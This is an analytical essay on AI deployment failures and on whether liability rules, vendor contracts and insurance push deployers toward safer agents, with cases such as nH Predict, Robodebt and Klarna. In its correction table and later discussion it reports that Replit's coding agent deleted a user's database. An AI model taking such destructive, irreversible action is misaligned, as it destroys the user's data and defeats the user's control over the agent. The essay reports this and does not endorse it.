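The Air Canada ruling came 15 months after the airline's chatbot gave the wrong answer and a year after an employee admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading. Reporters who checked the airline's website a few days after the ruling could not find the chatbot.

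### The lawsuit over nH Predict

UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, faces a lawsuit over software called nH Predict. Its subsidiary naviHealth has used the software since July 2019 for patients who need nursing care after a hospital stay. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide publicly funded health insurance, mostly to older people. Patients and the families of patients who had died sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used the software in place of doctors' judgment to deny care. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

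No court has decided who is right. A judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them but allowed two based on the insurance contract, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The question is whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in the plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

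The order cites an October 2024 report by US Senate staff, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care claims more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and its software in 2019. The increase could mean that the company began rejecting valid claims or that it had previously approved unnecessary care. The original complaint alleges that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% appealed.

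If both figures are right, wrongful denials would cost the insurer very little. Patients would appeal two of every 1,000 denials, and about 1.8 would be reversed. If the care in question cost $10,000, reversals would cost the insurer an average of $18 per denial. As in Michigan, the reversal rate among appeals is weak evidence about the denials that were not appealed.

UnitedHealth's expected savings and its own quality checks are not yet public. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over documents on both, including projected savings from buying naviHealth, staff incentives and the work of its internal AI review board. These documents may show whether the company knew of errors, the kind of evidence Australia's Royal Commission had.

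The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026, to ask to sue on behalf of everyone affected. The court expects the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, objects to a late defense that would prevent courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. The defense matters because the plaintiffs want part of their premiums back. If they win that claim, the amount UnitedHealth owes will depend on the whole group's premiums, not on how many people appealed.

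### How long correction took

The times in the table run from the first use of each system or method, except that Replit's runs from the deletion, Commonwealth Bank's from the announcement of the job cuts, Ford's from its 2019 restructuring and Air Canada's from the wrong answer.

| Case | Who bore most of the loss | Saving expected | What preceded the change | Time to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
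| Replit's coding agent | The user | No figure | Deleted database and public complaint | Days |
| Commonwealth Bank | The bank and its staff | 45 jobs | Rising calls and union pressure | About 4 weeks |
| Klarna | Klarna and its customers | $40 million in 2024 | Lower quality, according to its chief executive | About 15 months |
| Air Canada | Customers | No figure | Tribunal ruling | 15 months |
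| MiDAS in Michigan | Benefit claimants | No single figure | Backlog of appeals and a lawsuit | 22 months |
| Ford | Ford and car owners | No figure | Defects and recall costs | About 4 years |
| Robodebt in Australia | Benefit recipients | A$1.7 billion over five years | Court cases and a legal opinion | More than 4 years |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Parents | No single figure | Court ruling | About 6 years |
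| nH Predict | Patients, if the allegations are true | Not public | Lawsuit still open | No admitted fault after 7 years |

The deployer bore the loss in the two cases corrected fastest, while other people bore it, or allegedly did, in the two that lasted longest. But Klarna took as long as Air Canada to correct its failure, and Ford, which was losing billions, took about as long as the Australian government. Michigan's agency stopped its automatic fraud findings sooner than Ford rebuilt its engineering staff, although the state had hardly begun to pay for its mistakes.

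Ford's delay probably has more to do with how long defects take to appear. A weak part may not fail until thousands of drivers have used it for years, whereas Commonwealth Bank's managers could count the calls each morning and Lemkin saw that his data had gone. Quick feedback isn't enough either, since Australian officials knew before the launch that almost all averaged debts were wrong. Deployers seem to correct failures quickly when they bear the loss and can see it soon. An agent that makes a rare, expensive mistake at the deployer's own cost may therefore go uncorrected for as long as Ford's problems did.

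The pattern may also come partly from which cases become famous. A company that harms customers for a week and then stops rarely makes the news, whereas one that continues for six years causes a scandal, so long delays will be overrepresented among well-known cases of third-party loss. Nine cases are too few to correct for this, and the delays aren't all measured in exactly the same way.

### Mistakes or sensible experiments

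A sensible company may try an agent and then change its plans, as in the three-month trial. Klarna is the closest match. Its human agents worked for outside suppliers, so it could change their number fairly easily. It tracked satisfaction and repeat inquiries from the beginning. Siemiatkowski had said in 2024 that customers should still be able to talk to a person, so his 2025 statement was less of a reversal than it seemed. Klarna gave its AI more work afterwards.

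On this reading, Siemiatkowski was describing an adjustment when he expressed regret about quality, and Klarna's lower costs may have been worth some loss of quality. He also had reasons to emphasize different things at different times. Leggett notes that the heaviest cost-cutting coincided with preparations to sell shares to the public, when a large saving would have appealed to investors.

McDonald's test of AI order-taking at drive-throughs may be another reasonable experiment. Ivanova reports that the company ended it after three years. One customer's order came to 260 Chicken McNuggets. Customers can see such a mistake before paying, so the test risked little. A test can be worth running even if the company then decides against the technology.

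The argument is weaker for Commonwealth Bank, which announced the job cuts before it had properly checked whether it still needed the workers. It could undo the decision cheaply because it did so within weeks, but Ford lost experienced people in 2019 and spent three years finding 350 others. Poon himself called Ford's faith in AI mistaken. Keeping the old staff until the new system is shown to work costs money, but it lets a company reverse a bad decision.

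Surveys suggest that many companies invest without much idea of what they will learn. Ivanova cites an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives in which one in four AI projects had delivered the promised return. That rate alone isn't alarming, since a firm that spends $1 million on each of four projects makes money if the one success brings in more than $4 million. But 64% of the executives said that fear of falling behind leads them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value of those technologies. Such a firm may not have decided which result would make it stop.

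Experimenting is also easier to defend when the company itself bears the consequences of failure. Lemkin chose to test a new agent on his own database. Moffatt had not agreed to test Air Canada's chatbot, and got the money back only by going to a tribunal. If the allegations about nH Predict are true, patients recovering from hospital stays bore the consequences of its errors, and UnitedHealth learned about a wrong denial mainly when a patient appealed.

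## Whether liability changes what deployers do

Commonwealth Bank corrected its mistake within weeks, partly because it bore the losses itself. When the losses fall on someone else, liability law can give a deployer the same reason to act by making it pay for them. How strong that reason is depends on how often victims sue and win.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

Suppose an agent has already harmed a customer. On average, the deployer will pay

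expected payment = H × c × s

Here H is the harm, c is the chance that the victim brings a claim, and s is the chance that the claim succeeds.

In the worked example, the firm expects to pay $200,000 × c × s for the cheaper agent's added harm, which exceeds the $120,000 saving when c × s is above 60%.

If one victim in three sues and every claim succeeds, the firm's added loss is about $67,000. Lower court costs might raise the share who sue to two in three, which would increase the added loss to about $133,000 and lead the firm to switch to the better agent. But if only 80% of those claims succeeded, the added loss would be about $107,000 and the firm would keep the cheaper agent.

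Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, propose raising the damages instead. They argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The total award should then be

D = H × 1/(c × s)

Dividing the harm by the chance of being held liable gives damages that offset the firm's chance of escaping liability. If the harm is $10 million and one victim in three sues and wins, the firm should pay $30 million, of which $20 million is punitive. With a 2% added chance of harm, the firm's added expected loss is 2% × 1/3 × $30 million = $200,000, equal to the added expected harm.

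The table shows the added loss that four firms would count under each arrangement, if every claim succeeds.

| Firm | Saving | One victim in three sues | Two in three sue | One in three sues, damages tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the chances and can pay any award | $120,000 | $67,000 | $133,000 | $200,000 |
| Treats both chances as zero | $120,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Knows the chances but has only $4 million | $120,000 | $27,000 | $53,000 | $27,000 |
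| Can pay any award and gets the cheaper agent for $0.25 a request | $250,000 | $67,000 | $133,000 | $200,000 |

Only the first firm switches to the more expensive agent as liability awards grow. A manager who ignores the risk also ignores a larger award, and the firm with $4 million can't pay one. The last firm is right to keep the cheaper agent, whatever the size of the award.

Higher damages may even lead large companies to create more firms with little to lose, by moving risky work into small subsidiaries. The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that companies' efforts to avoid liability for long-term hazards had raised the number of small US corporations by about 20% since 1967. A company that automates claims handling could avoid liability in a similar way by giving the work to a contractor with few assets.

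A court can use the multiplier well only if it knows how likely the firm is to escape liability. Someone who has lost $10 million will probably sue. If all such victims sued and courts still tripled the damages, the firm would expect an added loss of $600,000 and reject even the $0.25 agent, even though that agent is the right choice for it.

US courts can also multiply damages only so far. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will seldom be constitutional. A total award of about ten times the harm makes up for a one-in-ten chance of being held liable, but not for much lower chances. If harmed customers sued as rarely as UnitedHealth's patients allegedly appealed, at about two in 1,000, the award would have to be about 500 times the harm.

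Polinsky and Shavell write that punitive damages against a company often fall on its shareholders and customers rather than on the employees who were at fault.

Class actions increase the share of harmed customers who claim compensation. If an agent overcharges 10,000 customers by $1,000 each, hardly any of them will sue alone, but one lawsuit can claim the whole $10 million. In the United States, companies can often prevent this by contract. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court let them enforce clauses that send customers to individual arbitration and bar class actions. Suppose a lower-quality agent causes an extra $200,000 in customer losses. If such a clause cut the share of customers who claim from 90% to 5%, the firm would pay $10,000 of those losses instead of $180,000, with no change in the agent.

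### Who is liable for an agent's acts

*Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of US federal court opinions, found that judges usually resolve disputes about AI under existing legal doctrines, and called the result "piecemeal" governance. A deployer therefore has to work out its liability from contract, negligence and discrimination law, and from a few newer statutes.

The simplest rule is that a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers, as the tribunal held in Moffatt's case against Air Canada. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but lawyers and officials often cite the case. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, the Law Commission of England and Wales cited it in a July 2025 paper that also identified gaps where nobody would be responsible for harm caused by autonomous AI.

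California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that they aren't liable because the system caused the harm autonomously. This removes one argument that could widen gaps in liability. Defendants can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was partly to blame.

Those remaining arguments matter most under a negligence rule. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects UK disputes to depend on whether a company designed reasonable controls, given what people knew at the time, and put them into practice. That standard helps deployers that kept records of their testing. It also gives deployers a reason to document checks, which a court can see, even when a better agent would prevent more harm.

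#### Discrimination by hiring software

*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, may make vendors liable for harm alongside their customers. Derek Mobley applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and alleges that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 the judge let the claim proceed that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense, meaning someone who acts on their behalf, so discrimination law could apply to it directly.

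In May 2025 the judge let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. Workday had told the court that customers used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. Applicants rejected by employers that used the same software have a much stronger reason to sue its vendor together than any one of them has to sue an employer alone.

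#### Colorado's shorter law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care and to assess the systems' impact every year, but the state repealed it before it took effect. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the repeal to growing concern about overregulation, including the Trump administration's opposition to state AI laws.

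Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement for Colorado's AI Act on May 14, 2026. It covers technology that materially influences important decisions about consumers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments but retains duties to disclose the technology and keep records. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

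Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, adds that companies get 60 days to correct a violation. A deployer that expects a warning may wait for it before spending anything on compliance. Developers and deployers still share liability for discrimination according to how much each was at fault.

#### The European Union

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will make it easier for some victims to win compensation for harm from products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for harm from a defect even if they were careful. If a defendant withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court will presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect when one is likely but the technology is too complex for the victim to prove it.

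The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not have helped Moffatt or the people whom Robodebt wrongly billed. It also excludes data that people use for their work, and only individuals can claim, so it does not compensate a firm whose agent deletes business records. Most deployers aren't manufacturers, though a company can become one by selling an agent under its own name or substantially modifying it.

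The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to hold deployers liable for harm. Courts could have ordered deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumed that a deployer's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

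The EU's AI Act instead regulates deployers before anything goes wrong. Deployers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess benefit claims, must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. They must monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and stop using it if it seems dangerous. The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly sales, whichever is higher. An ordinary customer service agent is usually not high-risk, so these duties wouldn't apply to the firm in the worked example.

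The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on August 2, 2026. In May, EU institutions reached a political agreement to delay them until December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and until August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A company that buys hiring software this month can therefore use it for about a year before the duties apply.

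### What vendor contracts leave with the deployer

A deployer that pays a victim usually can't recover much of the money from the vendor, because their contract limits the vendor's liability. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms, for example, have limited each side's liability, with some exceptions, to about what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The terms also exclude lost profits and other indirect losses. Vendors often promise to defend deployers against copyright claims, but rarely against claims that an agent gave someone bad advice.

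In the worked example, such a cap would limit the liability of the cheaper agent's vendor to $180,000, less than 2% of a $10 million claim. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re likewise concludes in a report that companies deploying other firms' tools carry most of the risk, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026).

The cap also weakens the vendor's reason to improve its product. Making the cheaper agent as safe as the better one would prevent $200,000 of expected harm a year but save the vendor only $3,600 (2% of $180,000). The change would be worthwhile for the vendor only if customers would pay more for a safer agent, and a manager who treats the risk as zero won't pay more.

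Without liability caps, a manager could learn about an agent's risk from its price, if each vendor had to pay every claim and raised its price to cover the expected cost.

| Agent | Current price per request | Expected claims per request | New price per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better agent | $1.50 | $0.50 | $2.00 |
| Cheaper agent | $0.90 | $1.50 | $2.40 |

When the vendor is liable and the better agent costs less as a result, even a manager who never thinks about lawsuits buys it. A firm with only $4 million in assets buys it too, because the vendor pays the victims. Vendor liability can therefore correct for both misperceived risk and thin assets, which deployer liability cannot.

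Having the vendor cover losses works only if it can pay the claims and knows how often its agent fails. It would also need to know how each customer uses the agent, since an agent that can issue refunds without approval is riskier than one that can only suggest them. If the vendor charged everyone the same price, careful customers would pay for careless ones, and the careless ones would have less reason to check the agent's work. The price would also include a kind of accident insurance. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that making businesses strictly liable can raise the cost of insuring against injury so much that the rule harms the people it is supposed to protect.

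Few lawmakers have limited what vendors and deployers can agree between themselves. Colorado's new law is an exception. According to Holland & Knight (2026), it voids contract clauses that would make one company pay for another's discriminatory use of the technology. This means neither the vendor nor the deployer can pass its own share of the blame for discrimination to the other.

### How often anyone sues a deployer

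The values of c and s for AI agents are unknown, but some recent counts suggest that lawsuits against deployers are rare. *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson (RAND, September 2026), examines both lawsuits and incidents. Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings* that they used one database of 249 lawsuits over generative AI and another of 713 public incidents.

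Of the lawsuits, 150 (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models, and the defendants were developers, not companies that had deployed a model. That leaves at most 99 lawsuits that could have been about what a model did in use, and some of those were also against developers. Sellers (2026) concludes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that deployers "barely register in the data yet".

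Misinformation and deepfakes, which are fake images, audio or video of real people, made up 599 of the 713 incidents (84%). Many of these probably involved a fraudster or prankster using a public tool, so there was no deployer to sue. The other 114 incidents are unlikely to include an agent that quietly denies refunds.

Dividing 249 by 713 would not give the share of incidents that lead to lawsuits, because the two databases cover different events and Romanosky and Robinson warn that incidents have not been fully confirmed. Neither database is likely to include cases where a customer complained and got a refund. The counts cover only generative AI, so they may also omit suits over older kinds of prediction software.

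Other counts show lawsuits growing quickly from a low level. Gallagher Re found more than 700 US suits over generative AI between 2020 and 2025, and the yearly number rose 978% from 2021. Its total is much higher than RAND's, so the two probably define an AI lawsuit differently. *Visible to the Court* found that the number of federal opinions about AI has more than doubled since 2023. About 11% of the opinions involved systems that predict or decide things.

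Trout and colleagues estimate that AI-related lawsuits roughly tripled while business spending on access to AI models grew 25-fold, so suits per dollar spent fell by almost 90%. Part of the gap may exist because lawsuits lag behind use. Patients sued UnitedHealth more than four years after its subsidiary began using nH Predict, so harm from agents that companies bought in 2026 may not reach a court until 2030.

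The small number of suits could mean that deployed agents seldom do serious harm. If so, firms that expect to pay little are right, and the cheaper agent may often be a sound choice. But harm may instead be common, with few suits because victims don't notice it, can't prove it or settle in private. Some evidence supports this second possibility. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, yet it isn't among the top 20 categories in insurance claims. The insurer Allianz says this is partly because many AI losses are recorded under headings such as cyber or product liability. Allianz has an interest in customers worrying about AI, but its explanation is plausible, since few insurers yet record whether AI played a part.

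Proof is another obstacle, because the company usually holds the records that would show what its system did. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) surveyed cases in which people sued AI developers or deployers and found disputes over access to evidence at every stage, from the first motion to dismiss to challenges after a conviction. The plaintiffs in the nH Predict case waited more than two years for an order for key documents. A victim with a small loss would have given up long before then, and a deployer that knows this can reasonably estimate that both c and s are well below the 60% threshold for c × s.

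### Medical malpractice and product liability

No study has measured whether deployers buy better agents when liability rises. The closest evidence about AI is Lee and colleagues' finding that managers planned less automation after being reminded of existing law.

There is far more evidence on how liability affects doctors. Like deployers, they handle thousands of cases, seldom make a disastrous mistake and face claims from few of the people they harm. US states have changed their malpractice rules at different times, which lets researchers compare states.

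Doctors respond to liability. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan reported in 1996 that hospital spending on elderly heart patients fell by 5% to 9% in states that directly limited malpractice awards, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. In 2019 Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied US military hospitals, where active-duty patients can't sue over negligent care. Immunity from lawsuits lowered hospital spending by about 5%, and patients did no worse on any outcome the researchers measured.

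Doctors who fear lawsuits seem to order extra tests and treatment that protect them more than their patients. A deployer might similarly add disclaimers and require an employee to approve every reply, even if the employee doesn't read it. These steps would look good in court, but the agent would fail just as often.

The evidence on whether malpractice liability improves patient safety is mixed. Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies in 2020 and found that most showed no link between the risk of malpractice claims and the quality of care. In 2022, however, Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found that preventable injuries in hospitals gradually became more common after several states capped damages between 2003 and 2005. Short studies can easily miss such a gradual effect, so earlier reviews may have underestimated deterrence.

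Changing what the law expects of doctors seems to matter more than changing how much they pay in damages. Some states switched from judging doctors by local custom to judging them by a national standard. Frakes found in 2013 that the switch closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a state's use of various treatments and the national rate. With Anupam Jena, he reported in 2016 that quality may improve when the law expects better care, while damage caps had no visible effect on it. This fits Shavell's conclusion that a clear negligence standard can make even firms with limited assets take care. Courts have no comparable standard for AI agents yet. A rule that a deployer must test an agent on a set number of difficult cases would be easier to follow than a duty of "reasonable care".

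Malpractice cases may understate how much liability could affect deployers, because insurers pay most awards and seldom charge a doctor much more after a claim. Product manufacturers are a closer match, but the evidence on them is no clearer. In 1988 George Priest compared US accident rates with the growth of product lawsuits and found no sign that accidents fell faster once courts had expanded liability, though other causes of accidents could have hidden a modest effect. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore reported in 1993 that manufacturers with higher liability costs spent more on research, but that very high costs discouraged it.

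Small aircraft provide a cleaner test. In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for most accidents in small planes at least 18 years old. These planes had already been built, so the law could change only how careful their owners were. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in 2012 that the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6% after the change. Owners who could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer seem to have flown less and chosen safer flights.

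Deployers resemble these owners because they decide what an agent may do and who checks it. Making vendors pay for all losses would build the full cost into the agent's price, but could also make deployers less careful. Splitting the loss by relative fault, as Colorado does for discrimination, leaves each side with some of it. But a court then has to work out whose decision caused the failure, which makes the victim's case even harder to prove.

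### New York's hiring-algorithm law

New York City has tried to make employers check their hiring software for bias before anyone sues. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

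Few employers appear to have posted audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance*, a paper published in 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Many may not use such software, and others may have decided that theirs doesn't "substantially" assist anyone, a judgment the law leaves to them. Outsiders can't tell these employers from the ones that ignored the law.

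Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation, and each day of use without an audit counts separately. An employer that used an unaudited tool on 250 working days could owe nearly $375,000. If the audit costs $20,000, paying for it makes financial sense once the chance of being penalized exceeds about 5%.

The chance of being caught breaking New York City's law on hiring software was probably low. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department enforcing the law had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one breaking the rules, but the comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Rejected candidates seldom know that software assessed them, so a system that relies on their complaints will miss most violations.

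Publishing an audit can also increase an employer's legal risk. If the audit shows that a tool selects far fewer women than men, a rejected candidate can use the results in a discrimination suit. Employers that expect bad results therefore have a reason to risk the fine for not publishing, and this reason is strongest for those with the most harmful tools.

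## Whether insurance changes what deployers do

A lawsuit over an agent's mistake may come years after the purchase, or never, but an insurance premium is due every year. Insurance could therefore put the expected loss in the budget next to the vendor's invoice, which the accounting rules do not do.

### A premium as a budget line

Suppose the firm in the worked example buys a policy that covers the whole $10 million claim. An insurer that knows the chance of a claim with each agent must charge at least $100,000 a year if the firm uses the better agent and $300,000 if it uses the cheaper one. Real insurers add a loading, an extra charge for expenses, profit and the capital they hold in case of a bad year. Even before the loading, the two premiums differ by more than the cheaper agent saves, so a manager can choose correctly by comparing the total bills, without thinking about lawsuits.

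The result depends on the policy's terms. The table includes only each year's bills, because a manager who ignores abstract losses would count only those.

| Policy | Better agent plus premium | Cheaper agent plus premium | Manager buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover, priced by agent | $400,000 | $480,000 | Better agent |
| Full cover, $200,000 for either agent | $500,000 | $380,000 | Cheaper agent |
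| Cover up to $5 million, priced by agent | $350,000 | $330,000 | Cheaper agent |
| No cover | $300,000 | $180,000 | Cheaper agent |

A flat premium of $200,000 would cover an insurer's claims if half its customers used each agent. But every customer could then save $120,000 by switching to the cheaper agent, and if they all did, the insurer would have to charge $300,000. Even at $200,000, a firm that kept the better agent would be paying twice its expected loss and might cancel. Economists call this loss of safer customers adverse selection, and it happens when an insurer can't tell which customers are risky.

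When insurance covers only part of a loss, the premium reflects only that part. The two premiums differ by more than the $120,000 saving only if the policy pays more than $6 million. Loading can cause the opposite mistake. If loading raises each premium by half, the gap between them grows to $300,000, and an insured firm would reject even the $0.25 agent, even though that agent saves $250,000 and is the right choice.

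The firms that most need a premium to correct their choice of agent are also unlikely to buy insurance. For the firm with only $4 million, the cheaper agent without insurance costs $300,000 a year, including the firm's own expected loss. With full cover, its cheapest option would cost $400,000 a year. The manager who treats the chance of a claim as zero sees any premium as wasted money. That manager can learn about the risk from a premium only if a law, a lender or a customer requires the firm to buy insurance.

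Texas provides evidence that compulsory insurance can work. The state began requiring oil and gas producers to hold bonds, a form of insurance that pays for cleanup if the producer doesn't do it. Judson Boomhower reported in 2019 that about 6% of producers left the market at once, mostly small companies that tended to have poor environmental records. Environmental outcomes then improved sharply.

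Even compulsory insurance doesn't help with harms that nobody claims for, because insurers base premiums on the claims they expect to pay. If one victim in three makes a claim, the premiums fall to about $33,000 and $100,000, and the cheaper agent again costs less overall. In a case like the one alleged against UnitedHealth, where about two patients in 1,000 appealed, premiums would hardly differ between a reliable system and an unreliable one.

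### When insurers reduce harm

Scholars have argued for decades about whether insurance makes people safer. Trout describes how insurance can cause moral hazard, where insured people take less care, and how insurers try to counter it. Moral hazard grows with the amount the policy pays. Insurers respond by setting deductibles (the part of a loss the customer pays first), charging risky customers more, inspecting them or refusing to insure them, and denying claims when customers have broken the policy's terms. Some insurers also fund safety research or lobby for stricter laws. Harm falls if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

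Trout argues that insurance can improve care only where firms were taking the wrong amount to begin with. In the worked example, the firm that knows the chances and bears the whole loss already buys the better agent, so insurance can only weaken its incentive. Insurance could help the firm with $4 million, the firm that is short of cash and the manager who thinks the chance of a loss is zero. Trout's other cases are firms that expect a government rescue and industries where competition discourages safety research.

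The framework implies that insurers can do most about rare disasters that harm outsiders, because customers can take their business elsewhere and firms learn about their own risks from frequent losses without an insurer's help. By this reasoning, insurance would do little about an agent that often gets small refunds wrong, but could do more about one that might, on rare occasions, cause great harm to people who never dealt with the deployer, if those people can make a claim.

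Trout applies the framework to the companies that develop the most advanced AI models, and proposes a law requiring them to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialized insurer that they own together. A single insurer would keep the benefit of any safety research it paid for, and no rival could win its customers by asking fewer questions. Conditions are less favorable for deployers, which are thousands of very different firms that buy from competing insurers.

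*The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), by Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, argues against relying on insurers. Critics like them point to insurers that charged too little to win customers, failed to cooperate with one another, and encouraged policyholders to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. An insurer can also earn more from riskier firms. An insurer that charges 20% more than the expected loss earns $60,000 a year from a firm with the cheaper agent and $20,000 from a firm with the better one. Unless a competitor offers safer firms a lower price, the insurer has little reason to recommend the better agent.

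In 2025 Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff extended the argument to AI, drawing on cybersecurity. Customers know much more about their own systems than insurers do, and the technology changes so quickly that past claims soon become a poor guide to future ones.

Both sides accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm. One of the best examples is anesthesia in the United States. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists pooled confidential claims records to learn what was going wrong. According to Trout and colleagues, doctors who adopted the resulting practices paid premiums 15% to 25% lower, and deaths from anesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better monitoring equipment spread during the same period, so insurers weren't responsible for the whole decline. They also had two advantages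 that insurers of AI agents lack, because anesthesiologists do similar work and deaths on the operating table don't go unnoticed.

### What cyber insurance did for security

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent because it also covers rare losses from software that changes quickly. Insurers have sold it for about three decades, and most researchers who have studied it doubt that it has made firms much more secure.

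Pricing was one weakness. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues examined cyber policies filed with US state regulators and reported in 2019 that some insurers charged a flat rate, others adjusted for revenue or industry, and only the more sophisticated ones took account of a customer's security. A firm paying a flat rate had no more reason to improve its security than the insured firm in the worked example has to buy the better agent.

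Where insurers do reward good security, the reward may be too small. Trout and colleagues report discounts of up to 25%, which would take $75,000 off the $300,000 premium. That would not persuade the firm to give up a $120,000 saving. The discount would have to exceed 40%, about the largest difference nuclear insurers have offered for good engineering.

Insurers also struggled to learn from breaches. Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods reported in 2022 that lawyers for breached companies often limited what investigators wrote down and whom they told, because a written report could help people suing the company. If insurers don't learn why a failure happened, they can't tell other customers how to avoid it.

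Competition also weakened insurers' demands, because few could insist on better security while premiums were low and they were chasing customers. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, surged in 2020 and 2021. Premiums jumped, and insurers commonly began to require safeguards such as a second login step. Trout and colleagues think that insurers could have blunted the surge by demanding these safeguards earlier. Like the Californians who saw the point of earthquake insurance after an earthquake, insurers reacted after the damage. Cover can also attract criminals, who may expect an insured company to pay a ransom, but that problem matters less for an agent's accidental mistakes.

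A German survey published by the insurer Allianz is more favorable. It found that losses at insured firms rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. But insured firms may have been more careful from the start. Insurers may also have dropped their riskiest customers as premiums rose, which would slow the growth in insured losses without making any firm more secure.

Trout and colleagues also compare cyber insurers by loss ratio, the share of premiums paid out in claims. The best 25% of insurers have consistently had ratios more than 20% below the market's, and the gap between the best and worst 25% widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. Trout and colleagues credit accurate pricing, careful selection of customers and help with security. However, an insurer can also lower its ratio by charging more, and in any year some insurers will have the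 lowest ratios through luck alone. Rejecting a careless firm also improves the insurer's results without making the firm safer.

### Cover for AI losses in late 2026

Trout and colleagues, citing the insurance broker Aon, report that as of March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in silent cover, meaning policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude the risk. In September, *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) described a divided market with no clear standard.

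Insurers worry that one error can produce thousands of claims. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a faulty AI inspection system that passes an entire run of defective products before anyone notices. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most US general liability insurers build on, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, lists what they remove:

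| Form | What the insurer no longer covers if generative AI caused it |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI as any system trained on data that can create content or responses, which includes agents built on language models. They exclude losses "arising out of" it, and Lyons expects disputes over how broadly that phrase applies. For example, if an employee acts on an AI-written summary, the insurer and the policyholder may disagree about whether the resulting loss arose out of the AI or the employee's decision.

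State regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusions insurers have filed, according to Trout and colleagues. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, counts 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force and finds no replacement cover from admitted (state-licensed) insurers. A record isn't the same as a policy, so the count doesn't show what share of firms has lost cover.

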